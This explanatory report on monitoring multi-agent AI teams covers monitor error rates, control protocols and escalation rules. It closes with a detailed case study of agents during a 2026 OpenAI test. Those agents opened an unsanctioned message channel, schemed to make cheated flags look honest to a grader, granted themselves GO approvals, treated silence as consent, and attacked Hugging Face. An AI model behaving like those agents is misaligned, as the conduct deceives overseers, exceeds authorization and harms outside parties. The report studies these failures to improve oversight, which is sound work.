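Testing a model in conversation is not enough to show whether it will use tools safely. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

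In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three open models. When a model chose what to do, its internal numbers still contained detectable information that an action was unsafe. The researchers then altered those numbers to push the model's stated judgement towards "block". This shifted its preferred action less than 11% as much as altering the numbers tied to the action itself. A model can therefore get better at recognising danger without acting more safely. The experiment measured preferences among listed tool calls, not completed actions.

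A promise to wait for approval is therefore no substitute for a software block on the installation command. For limits that software can't enforce, a monitor can list each agent's promises and compare them with that agent's later commands.

### Predicting a violation from the current state

A series of permitted actions can add up to a violation even if the rule never changes. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to someone outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, try to predict such violations with an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities at each step, and an absorbing one has states it can never leave, such as having sent the data.

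In a simple example, an agent hasn't yet read any sensitive data. At each step, it stays in that state with probability 0.5, reads sensitive data with probability 0.2, or finishes its task with probability 0.3. Once it has read the data, at each step it continues without finishing or violating the rule with probability 0.5, finishes safely with probability 0.3, or violates the rule with probability 0.2. Finishing and violating the rule are both absorbing states, which means the agent never leaves them.

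Let *a* be the chance that an agent that has read the data will eventually violate the rule. It either does so at the next step or stays where it is and faces the same chance again:

*a* = 0.2 + 0.5*a*, so *a* = 0.40

An agent that hasn't read the data can violate the rule only by reading them first. Its chance, *b*, is therefore

*b* = 0.2*a* + 0.5*b*, so *b* = 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16

Reading the data raises the chance of a violation from 16% to 40%. The chance of a violation within the next five steps is 13% before reading and 39% after. A good time to check whether the agent needs the data is therefore just before it reads it.

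With more states, the same calculation uses matrices. *Q* contains the probabilities of moving among the states that aren't absorbing, and *R* contains the probabilities of moving from those states into absorbing ones. If *I* is the identity matrix, then

*N* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ and *B* = *NR*

*N* gives the average number of steps the agent spends in each state, and *B* gives its chance of ending in each absorbing state. In the example, an agent that starts in the state before reading spends an average of 0.8 steps in the state after reading. Multiplying this by the 0.2 chance of a violation at each of those steps gives 0.16 again.

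SafetyDrift uses five states, from "safe" to "violated". An agent's state depends on the sensitivity of the data it has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities from 285 runs by Claude Sonnet, with a separate chain for each of four types of task, and tested the monitor on 72 other runs. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs with a violation, an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 of the 38 violations and raised false alarms in 13 of the 34 safe runs.

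Much of this success probably comes from knowing the type of task. All 100 runs on communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, compared with 6 of the 157 on system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97% of the violations in the 357 runs, with false alarms in 12% of the safe ones. This rule is about as accurate as the monitor, although it wouldn't help decide when to step in. The labels are also crude, since an agent that read sensitive data and then sent an email counted as a violator even if it had removed everything sensitive from the email.

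Because the paper's chain has no state for finishing a task, it gives every agent a 100% chance of eventually violating the rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, so their monitor uses the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps. The next section covers how high that chance should be before the monitor raises an alarm.

The method also assumes that an agent's next state depends only on its current state. A statistical test rejected this assumption. Predictions of the next state were right 75.3% of the time using the current state alone, and 83.6% when they also used the two states before it. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler version because a monitor that remembered one earlier state detected no more violations and raised no fewer false alarms.

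The assumption is harder to accept for teams. Vaid's agents had the same kind of task and the same tools, but they cheated 4% or 94% of the time depending on what they had read in the record. An operator could add such history to the state, for example by noting whether a teammate has already broken the rule. But each addition increases the number of states, so the operator would need more recorded runs to estimate the probabilities.

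### A procedure for catching drift

An overseer can combine the lessons of these experiments in four steps, although no experiment has tried them together.

1. **Fix the mandate in writing.** Before the agents start, a person writes down the goal, the firm limits and who may change them. For the update, the text should also define downtime, which leaves less room to argue about "long" and "short". Software stores the text with a version number, and the agents cannot edit it.

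2. **Compare each plan with the mandate, not with the previous plan.** The monitor should receive the mandate, the new plan and the list of critical facts, but not the discussion in between, which might persuade it that each small change was reasonable. It needs the facts because a plan can hide a violation behind harmless words. "Routine maintenance" doesn't mention downtime, but the list shows that installation stops the server for about twenty minutes. For each limit, the monitor asks how the plan complies, and here it finds no approval.

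3. **Restate the limits at every handover.** Software inserts the exact text whenever one agent passes work to another, and again after every summary. The handover should also list what the receiving agent may do, and that list must not go beyond what the sender was allowed to do. The server agent's handover could read, "Prepare the installation. Do not start it without the manager's approval."

4. **Name who answers for safety.** One agent checks the whole plan against the mandate and has the power to hold the installation. A named person receives its escalations and answers for the result. In the example the manager leaves at 9 p.m., so the company must either name someone else for the rest of the night or have the agents wait until morning.

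If the monitor finds a violation, the overseer should warn the other agents before they read the shared record. The overseer should keep the evidence in its own log, not in the shared record, which the team uses as a model for its work.

### Drift or a justified change of plan

A comparison with the mandate will also flag good changes, because agents should revise their plans when they learn something new. To tell these from drift, an overseer can ask what new evidence led to the change and whether it affects only the plan or also a limit. Agents may revise the plan themselves if they have a good reason and stay within the limits, but only a person with the right authority may change a limit.

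| Change in the update example | What the record contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The installation moves from tonight to tomorrow. | The backup program's report that last night's backup failed | A justified change of plan |
| Restarts of under two minutes no longer need approval. | A message from the manager, sent at 4 p.m. | A new version of the mandate |
| The installation counts as routine maintenance. | Only the server agent's own description | Drift |
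| The team will install without approval because attackers have got past the filter. | A genuine security alert, but no permission | A conflict that a person must settle |

After the manager's message, the monitor should compare plans with the new version of the mandate. Otherwise it would raise false alarms about short restarts, and people might start to ignore it. The new version still doesn't cover a twenty-minute installation.

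The last case is the hardest, because the agents have a good reason to act and the mandate requires them to keep the service both secure and available. Li and colleagues accept that rules can conflict or change during the work, and want the system to show which rules are mandatory, which can be set aside and which conflicts a person must resolve, so that agents don't quietly make the trade-off themselves. If the company wants to let its agents install an emergency fix when nobody can be reached, it has to write that exception into the mandate beforehand.

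## Testing a monitor and deciding when the agents may act

The checks in the previous sections need a monitor, and monitors make mistakes. A monitor can let a bad plan through, or it can hold up so many good plans that people stop taking its alarms seriously. An operator has to choose what kind of monitor to use, measure how often it makes each kind of mistake, and decide beforehand what happens when it raises an alarm.

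### What the monitor reads, and when

Monitoring takes the least computation when it covers only the agent whose actions matter most. In the software-update example, that is the server agent. But if nobody has told the server agent about the vaccination campaign, its record will contain a sensible plan and the monitor will approve it. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can find the customer agent's warning to the security agent and detect that it never reached the server agent. The whole conversation is longer, though, and contains every agent's private data. One compromise is to run a check that needs little computation on each agent throughout, and read the whole conversation only before an action that is hard to reverse.

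Faults are easier to find in a finished record, which shows how the work turned out, but by then it is too late to prevent them. A monitor that runs during the work can use only what the agents have written so far. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor teams this way. After every step, the model either lets the team continue or raises an alarm that names the agent and step at fault. The study used about 2,300 runs of agent teams on mathematics, programming and search tasks, and held back 15% of them for testing.

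The trained monitor raised a false alarm in 2.4% of the safe runs and found the exact faulty step in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, found it in 54.0% but raised false alarms in 43.2% of safe runs. Checking at every step makes it more likely that a safe run will be interrupted, because one false alarm is enough. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks, it will interrupt about 18% of safe runs.

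These results may overstate how well the trained monitor works. Its training and test runs came from the same process, in which the researchers inserted some of the errors, and models can learn to recognise traces of the insertion. The monitor also did worst on search tasks, which are closest to ordinary office work. In one of these, a search agent returned the wrong town at step 3. The monitor identified the right agent but placed the error at step 5, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled the whole run safe.

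### Rules, models and people

Fixed rules, such as the block on the installation command until the manager approves, are fast, use little compute, and give the same answer every time. They can also catch some invented facts. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes statistical monitors that learn what normal runs look like and raise an alarm when a run differs. These monitors caught only one of three naturally occurring fabrications, and in one comparison they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. The paper instead uses a fixed check for fabrications, which tests whether the numbers an agent reports have a source.

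A model or a person, unlike a rule, can recognise that "routine maintenance" means twenty minutes of downtime. Using the agent itself for this check takes the least extra compute, because it already has the plan in its context, but agents judge their own work leniently.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate whether it was correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct piece of code gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ratings. The score fell from 0.99 when models rated their code in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when they rated it in the same reply that contained it. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

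The bias appeared when the code was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and longer reasoning didn't reliably remove it. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A monitor should therefore start from a fresh context, even if it runs on the same model as the agents. The bias was also weak or absent when models judged work by others, so an operator who tests a self-checking agent on other models' work will overestimate how well it checks its own.

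People must make some decisions themselves, even though they are slow and get tired. For example, a model can point out that the installation needs approval, but only the manager can approve it.

### Power to warn, pause or stop

After a warning, the agents still decide what to do, and they often don't use the warning well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of agent teams, using AI tools to label the errors. In most runs, the record contained evidence that would have prevented the failure. In a third, the fault was detected, but the response never removed it. If an action is hard to reverse, an alarm should therefore make the software hold it.

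Stopping the agents altogether is the right response if they try to get around a hold. But stopping them in the middle of an action can do harm. Ending the installation at 11.05 p.m., when it has converted half the appointment records, could leave the clinics with records that neither version of the software can read. The monitor therefore has to finish its check before the command starts.

A pause also gives the team a chance to try again. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested this with a detective game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, and another has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent names a suspect, which ends the game.

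The monitor uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word at the points where an agent writes a suspect's number, not the meaning of the messages. It calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which is the same measure as stance entropy but applied to one agent's options. If an agent gives one of four suspects a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.28. A simple classifier uses such measures and the number of turns so far to estimate the team's chance of winning. If the estimate is too low, the software restarts the conversation before the agent can name the wrong suspect.

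The table gives the results with the model Qwen2.5-72B on 180 test games, each played four times.

| Arrangement | Games won | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Best monitor, one restart allowed | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, two restarts allowed | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Best monitor, but only the uncertain agent's step repeated | 56.6% | 20.1 |

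The worst monitor used almost as many turns and achieved little, so most of the gain came from restarting at the right moment. Repeating one agent's step didn't help, perhaps because the misleading messages were still in the conversation. In a second experiment, where agents shared a fishing lake, the share of games in which the fish survived rose from 35% to 55% with restarts for one model. That experiment had only 20 games, so the difference could be due to chance.

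Barbi and colleagues also reviewed 50 of the alarms in the detective game. In 48% of them, an agent had stated something false, and in another 28% it had repeated its questions, lost track of its role or forgotten a fact. They found no agent error in the remaining 24%. That is a good record, but about four in ten games end in failure without a monitor, so there were many errors to find.

An uncertainty monitor won't catch an agent that is confidently wrong. If the server agent is sure that last night's backup is fine when it isn't, its probabilities will show little uncertainty. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. A restart helps only if the team hasn't yet done anything irreversible.

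### A monitor from a different model family

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents is likely to share their mistakes. A model from another company has different training data and methods, but its mistakes overlap with the agents' more than one might hope.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines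 AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that models' blind spots may become more alike just as people rely more on AI to check AI.

Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. Such shared errors are hard to detect because they can leave no contradiction between the judges (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

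A monitor from another model family is still a reasonable default, but an operator should measure what it adds. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 known failures. If their errors were independent, both would miss only about one of the same failures. If they miss eight of the same failures, adding the second monitor catches only two more. Giving the second monitor different evidence, such as the tool outputs instead of the team's summary, may help more than changing its model.

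### Monitors that discuss what they read

Several monitors can also confer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read records of 50 runs by an office agent. In 25 of the runs, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful second task and wrote innocent-looking reasoning to hide it. Each model rated every run from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certainly harmful). Groups of three, one from each company, then discussed the run in very short messages until they agreed on a rating.

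The researchers scored the ratings with the Brier score, the squared difference between a prediction and the truth, so lower is better. If a harmful run counts as 1, a rating of 8 out of 10 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and a rating of 3 scores 0.49. Discussion produced a better score than averaging the separate ratings in 19 of the 25 harmful runs. The harmless runs left almost no room for improvement, because none had an average rating above 2.8.

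This seems to contradict the advice to collect agents' accounts separately after a failure, but these monitors differed from those agents in having no part in the work and in coming from three companies. In two of the study's other experiments, on counting objects in a photograph and reviewing research papers, groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. The researchers didn't repeat that comparison with the agent runs.

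The study doesn't show that an operator should always let monitors talk to each other. Anthropic's model alone did about as well on the harmful runs as the groups did, although nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. The paper gives no detection rate, so it isn't clear how many harmful runs would have set off an alarm. The 25 harmless runs are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even a monitor with a true rate of 11% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 25 runs.

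### Why most alarms are false

Even a low false alarm rate matters a great deal when real failures are rare. Suppose a company's agents hold 10,000 deliberations in a month, 10 of which lead to a dangerous plan. A monitor detects 90% of the dangerous plans and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other deliberations.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless plans | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

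Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, or about one in twelve. Catching all ten dangerous plans would barely change that share, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones. A false-alarm rate of 2.4%, like that of the monitor trained by Zhang and colleagues, would produce about 240 false alarms, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate would produce more than 4,300.

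By the same arithmetic, a test can overstate how often a monitor's alarms are right. If half the test cases are failures, as in the experiment with the three small models, 99% of the alarms from a monitor with these error rates would be right. An operator should therefore take the two error rates from the test but estimate the share of dangerous plans from the team's own work.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the second monitor doesn't flag the same harmless plans as the first, which is another reason to measure shared errors.

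### Acting only when similar debates went well

Besides monitoring for signs of trouble, an operator can require positive evidence that the team's answer is reliable before the team may act on it. Wang and colleagues' act-or-defer method gets this evidence from the outcomes of past debates.

In a simple version, the operator finds 50 earlier debates that resemble the current one and sees that the team was right in 47 of them, or 94%. The true chance of being right could be lower, because the team may have been lucky in those 50. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a cautious estimate. If *p* is the share of right answers in *n* independent cases, then with 95% confidence the true chance is at least

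*p* − √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

For 50 cases, the amount subtracted is 0.173, so the bound is about 0.77. If the operator requires at least 0.90, the team has to defer, or hand the decision to a person. If the team had been right in 940 of 1,000 similar debates, the share would still be 94%, but the amount subtracted would be only 0.039, so the bound would be about 0.901 and the team could act.

The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If, compared with deferring, a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.90. If it does 99 times as much harm, the chance has to be above 0.99.

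**How the paper's bound works.** Three agents running on different models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, software describes the state of the debate with two numbers, the agents' support for the leading answer and its lead over the next one. It then finds the 128, 256 and 512 past debates whose numbers at that round were closest, and computes a bound for each group:

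*L* = *q* − *b* − √(ln(12 / *δ*) / 2*k*)

Here *q* is the share of the *k* past debates in which the leading answer was right. The term *b* allows for differences between those debates and the current one, and it grows as they become less similar. The number 12 appears because the software calculates up to twelve bounds (three group sizes in each of four rounds), and each additional bound raises the chance that one is too high by luck. After each round, the team acts if the highest of the three bounds reaches the threshold. Otherwise it debates another round, or defers if that was the fourth.

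The operator sets a budget for wrong actions beforehand, and this budget determines the threshold. With a budget of 15%, the paper reserves 3 percentage points for the chance that a bound is too high (*δ*) and 2 for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The remaining 10 points are the risk the team may take when it acts, so the threshold is 0.90. The table shows the results at that threshold.

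| Test | Right if the team always acted | Share of debates where it acted | Right when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 84% | 29.8% | 98.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 92% | 74.9% | 98.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 95% | 0% | – |
| LogiQA (logic) | 76% | 0% | – |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 72% | 0% | – |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 66% | 0% | – |

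Agreement among the agents was a much weaker guide. On MMLU-Pro, a rule that let the agents act whenever all three agreed allowed action in 94.5% of debates, and the agents were right in 84.5% of those.

The method is so cautious that it never let the team act on ARC-Challenge, although the team was right 95% of the time. With 512 past debates, the last term of the formula is 0.077, so the share of right answers has to be nearly 98% to reach a threshold of 0.90, even before subtracting *b*. A threshold of 0.95 was impossible to reach on any test, because a perfect record in 512 debates gives at most 0.923. The method also needs many past debates. When the researchers kept only a quarter of them for one test, the share of debates where the team acted fell from 26.8% to 0.1%.

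The paper's headline figures look better because they use much larger budgets. On BIG-Bench Hard, the team acted in 84% of debates and used only 9% of its budget, but that budget allowed wrong actions in 33% of debates, when always acting would have been wrong in only 8%. A simple threshold on the agents' support for the leading answer was also about as accurate as the paper's method once the researchers tuned it to act equally often. The method's advantage is that the operator states the acceptable risk before the team starts work.

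**When new cases don't resemble old ones.** If a debate produces unusual numbers, its nearest neighbours are far away, so *b* grows and the team defers, as it should. But the method can detect only differences that appear in its two numbers. In the update example, the newest backup is three days old, which neither number reflects. If all four agents agree to install, the debate will look like hundreds of earlier ones about routine updates that went well.

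The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A new model, tool or kind of task breaks that assumption, and the operator should then make the team defer until it has built up new records. Pooling different tasks can also hide poor performance on one of them. Wang and colleagues used all eight subjects in MMLU-Pro to choose one rule for setting the budget, then applied it to each subject separately. Because the rule allows more mistakes where questions are harder, it set the budget for law at 80%. The team acted on 74.3% of the law questions and was right on only 73.0% of those.

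The method suits frequent decisions whose outcomes people can check later, such as sorting support requests, but not rare actions that could do severe damage. At a threshold of 0.99, the paper's formula would require about 30,000 similar debates, all ending in the right decision. A less cautious calculation, at 95% confidence, still requires about 300 debates without an error, and no company has installed 300 updates after a backup failed. For such actions, firm limits and a person's approval are better protection than a statistical bound.

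### Delay, cost and tired reviewers

An alarm is useful only if someone can respond in time. Suppose the monitor reads the record every 30 minutes and takes 5 minutes to check it, and the manager needs 20 minutes to decide. A problem that appears just after one reading may take 55 minutes to settle. Because the manager leaves at 9 p.m., any change to the plan after 8.05 p.m. could come too late. It is better to start a check whenever the plan changes.

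Checking more often means processing more tokens. If a record grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, reading it once at the end takes 200,000 tokens. Rereading all of it after every step takes about 10 million, fifty times as many. An operator can reduce the total by running fixed rules at every step and using a model only when a rule is triggered, the plan changes or an agent requests a consequential action.

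Reviewers' attention is usually the scarcest resource. At 15 minutes each, the 109 alarms in the earlier example would take 27 hours to review. A reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right 92% of the time, which helps explain approval fatigue. Software can help by merging alarms with the same cause and showing the evidence as well as a score. A reviewer can check "The plan involves twenty minutes of downtime, and the log contains no approval" in seconds, but given only "risk 0.83" would have to read the whole conversation. If there are still too many alarms to read properly, the operator should have the agents do less on their own rather than rush the reviewers.

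### Planted test cases

In live use, nobody sees the failures the monitor misses. To estimate how many there are, an operator can add deliberations with known faults to the monitor's queue and count how many it catches. For the update team, the faulty deliberations might contain a plan that omits the failed backup, a summary that changes "any downtime" to "long outages", or an approval with no name attached. The test should also include harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a genuine change of mandate from the manager.

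A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a monitor catches faults. If it catches 27 of 30, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of only 68% on its detection rate, with 95% confidence. If it catches 270 of 300, the bound rises to 83%. Planted faults also tend to be more obvious than natural ones, so the operator should include real failures from the team's own past. The operator can also run the monitor on the record of a past incident, as OpenAI did with the incident described in the next section.

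The test should also compare the monitor with a very simple rule, because a monitor that can't beat one may have learned only that failed runs are often longer than successful ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that always blaming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on its tests. The same rule did little better than chance on failures where rerunning the work confirmed which step was decisive.

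The operator should pass some planted cases on to the human reviewers, because even a perfect monitor is no help if people approve everything it flags. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. The planted cases must be unable to trigger a real action, and they must stay out of the agents' shared record, where the agents might copy them. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the agents' model, the monitor or the monitor's instructions.

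### Rules for escalation

The company should decide what each kind of alarm does before the agents start work. The rules for the update team could look like this:

| What the monitor finds | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents give slightly different installation times | Warns the agents and logs the difference | The agents |
| A critical fact is missing from the plan | Pauses the plan and sends the fact to every agent again | The agents, then a person if the fact is still missing |
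| The plan breaks a firm limit or lacks an approval | Blocks the installation command | The manager |
| The team has too few similar cases behind it | Blocks the command | The manager |
| An agent tries to get around a block or alter the log | Stops all the agents and withdraws their access | The manager and the security staff |

The agents should not be able to lift a block, even by voting again. While they wait, they may continue with work that is easy to undo, such as making and testing a new backup.

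The manager needs a short message with the proposed action, the reason for the alarm, the log entries behind it, the risks of acting and of waiting, and the deadline for a decision. For the update, it could say that installation at 11 p.m. would stop the service for about twenty minutes as bookings open, that the newest usable backup is three days old, and that waiting would leave the server dependent on a filter that blocks only the known attack. The message should go out well before 9 p.m. and report any disagreement among the agents, because "the team recommends installation" would hide the database agent's doubts.

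The rules also have to cover what happens when nobody answers. Silence must never count as approval. For most actions, the safe default is to do nothing, unless the mandate names a second person to call or allows the agents a limited emergency step.

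## A worked case: the message board used by OpenAI agents in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 left a large enough record to try these checks on real agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to write to one another, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings, which a longer technical report sets out in full. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

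### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and must use it to get a hidden piece of data called the flag. A grader program then marks the answer. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

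OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they all used the same internal server to install software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed that it could leave messages on this server and used it to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

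On 10 July, one agent found passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the open internet and posted them. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. They read private data and copied some of the company's code. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

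### A false belief about the grader

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that anyone could calculate the flags from public information. Another agent later captured a real flag and confirmed that the calculation matched it. From then on, agents could have handed in calculated flags and received full marks. Most didn't, because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw.

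An overseer who traced this belief to its evidence would have found the paper that introduced ExploitGym and the code published with it. Some agents had read both, and both describe a grader that checks the method. But they describe the public version of the grader, and OpenAI was running its own. The claim that OpenAI's grader also checked the method was therefore an inference and should have been labelled as one.

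Some messages kept the uncertainty, including one quoted by OpenAI that warned only that a calculated flag might fail. But when the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a successor, it simply described the grader as strict. OpenAI doesn't date that warning, so the doubt may have faded over time, or two agents may have worded the same belief differently. Either way, the many agents that repeated the belief did not confirm it independently, because they relied on the same documents or on one another.

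The agents had no good way to test it. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never learns its score. Some agents left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents themselves had stopped. The best of these revealed the start of the command that ran the grader, but not whether the grader checked the method.

The group did correct beliefs that it could test. When agents' computers began to restart for no obvious reason, one theory was that they were running out of memory. This theory lost support as agents reported restarts when memory was not short. One agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and others soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong. The agents could not refute the belief about the grader with observations like these, although anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could have settled the question.

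The belief led to projects to make calculated flags look honestly obtained. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these projects took up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack. One agent, which they call PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

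The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to this analysis, 97 of the 100 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these results carefully. Some agents also thought Hugging Face might host part of the test, and the investigators couldn't find out why.

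OpenAI found that many agents were still continuing the attack days after they had obtained the correct flag, even though this didn't improve their score. Correcting the belief early would have removed the main reason for the attack, but the agents could then have submitted their calculated flags and cheated successfully. Monitoring therefore has to check whether agents are authorized to do what they plan, as well as whether the evidence supports their beliefs.

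### From one task to the aims of a group

The agents' aims moved away from the task in steps:

| When | What agents were trying to do | How it compares with the task |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Obtain a flag by using the named flaw | This is the task. |
| Evening of 8 July | Get ideas from other agents | OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. |
| Night of 8 July | Calculate flags from public information | The instructions allowed only the named flaw. |
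| 9 and 10 July | Make calculated flags look honestly obtained | The aim is now to deceive the grader. |
| 11 July | Break into Hugging Face for information about the grader | The work now harms a company outside the test. |

Each step looks like an attempt to rescue the previous one. A monitor that compared the agents' plans with the task, rather than with their earlier plans, could have raised an alarm on the first evening. At least one agent made this comparison and wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

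Some agents eventually gave up their own tasks for the group. Several projects needed experiments that could crash the agent running them or make it fail. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had little computing budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had already seen its calculated flag, so the grader would fail it anyway, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have gone ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm this. The argument that persuaded it depended on the false belief about the grader, since KAM1196A could still have received full marks.

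It is hard to say how much of this the group caused. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have used their peers' behaviour to justify what they were doing anyway. The experiments on how cheating spreads avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees, which nobody did here.

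Agents were also more likely to discuss difficult tasks on the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Agents with larger computing budgets were more likely to take part.

Some of the drift happened in training, before the test began. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and earned a reward for doing so. Restating the mandate at every handover might not undo habits that training has rewarded.

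### Permission from other agents

The agents developed their own customs for approving work. They used GO to mean an agent could proceed, HOLD to ask others to wait, and VETO to forbid a plan. An overseer who searched the record only for approvals could have thought the work was well regulated.

In one case, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's servers but wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

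The GO message gave no new authority, because its sender had no more right to permit the action than its recipient. OpenAI had authorised attacks only on the test programs, and nobody had asked Hugging Face for permission. The deadline also discouraged the first agent from asking anyone else. To catch this, a monitor has to check whether each approval traces back to a person with the right to give it, which this one did not.

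Another agent announced a higher-stakes plan and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, got no reply, and treated the silence as permission. Wijk and colleagues call the lack of a reply predictable.

Other agents took more care. A file that one team depended on disappeared, and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. A teammate tested its own copy, looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file only when nobody objected. The responsible agent later returned and thanked it. This was sensible teamwork, but the file was part of a project to tamper with the test, which shows that agents can follow a careful procedure for a forbidden purpose.

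Agents did not always respect holds. When JAN183411, a coordinator of the attack, asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "Need respect JAN hold." Another agent complained that others had "ignored our pause requests". A third found passwords for a cloud service and reasoned that it could try them because nobody on the board had posted a hold. The holds mostly kept agents from interfering with one another and did little to keep them within their mandate.

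On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who wrote them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. Agents who signed their messages still had no right to say GO. In at least one case, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

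### Agents that refused or objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

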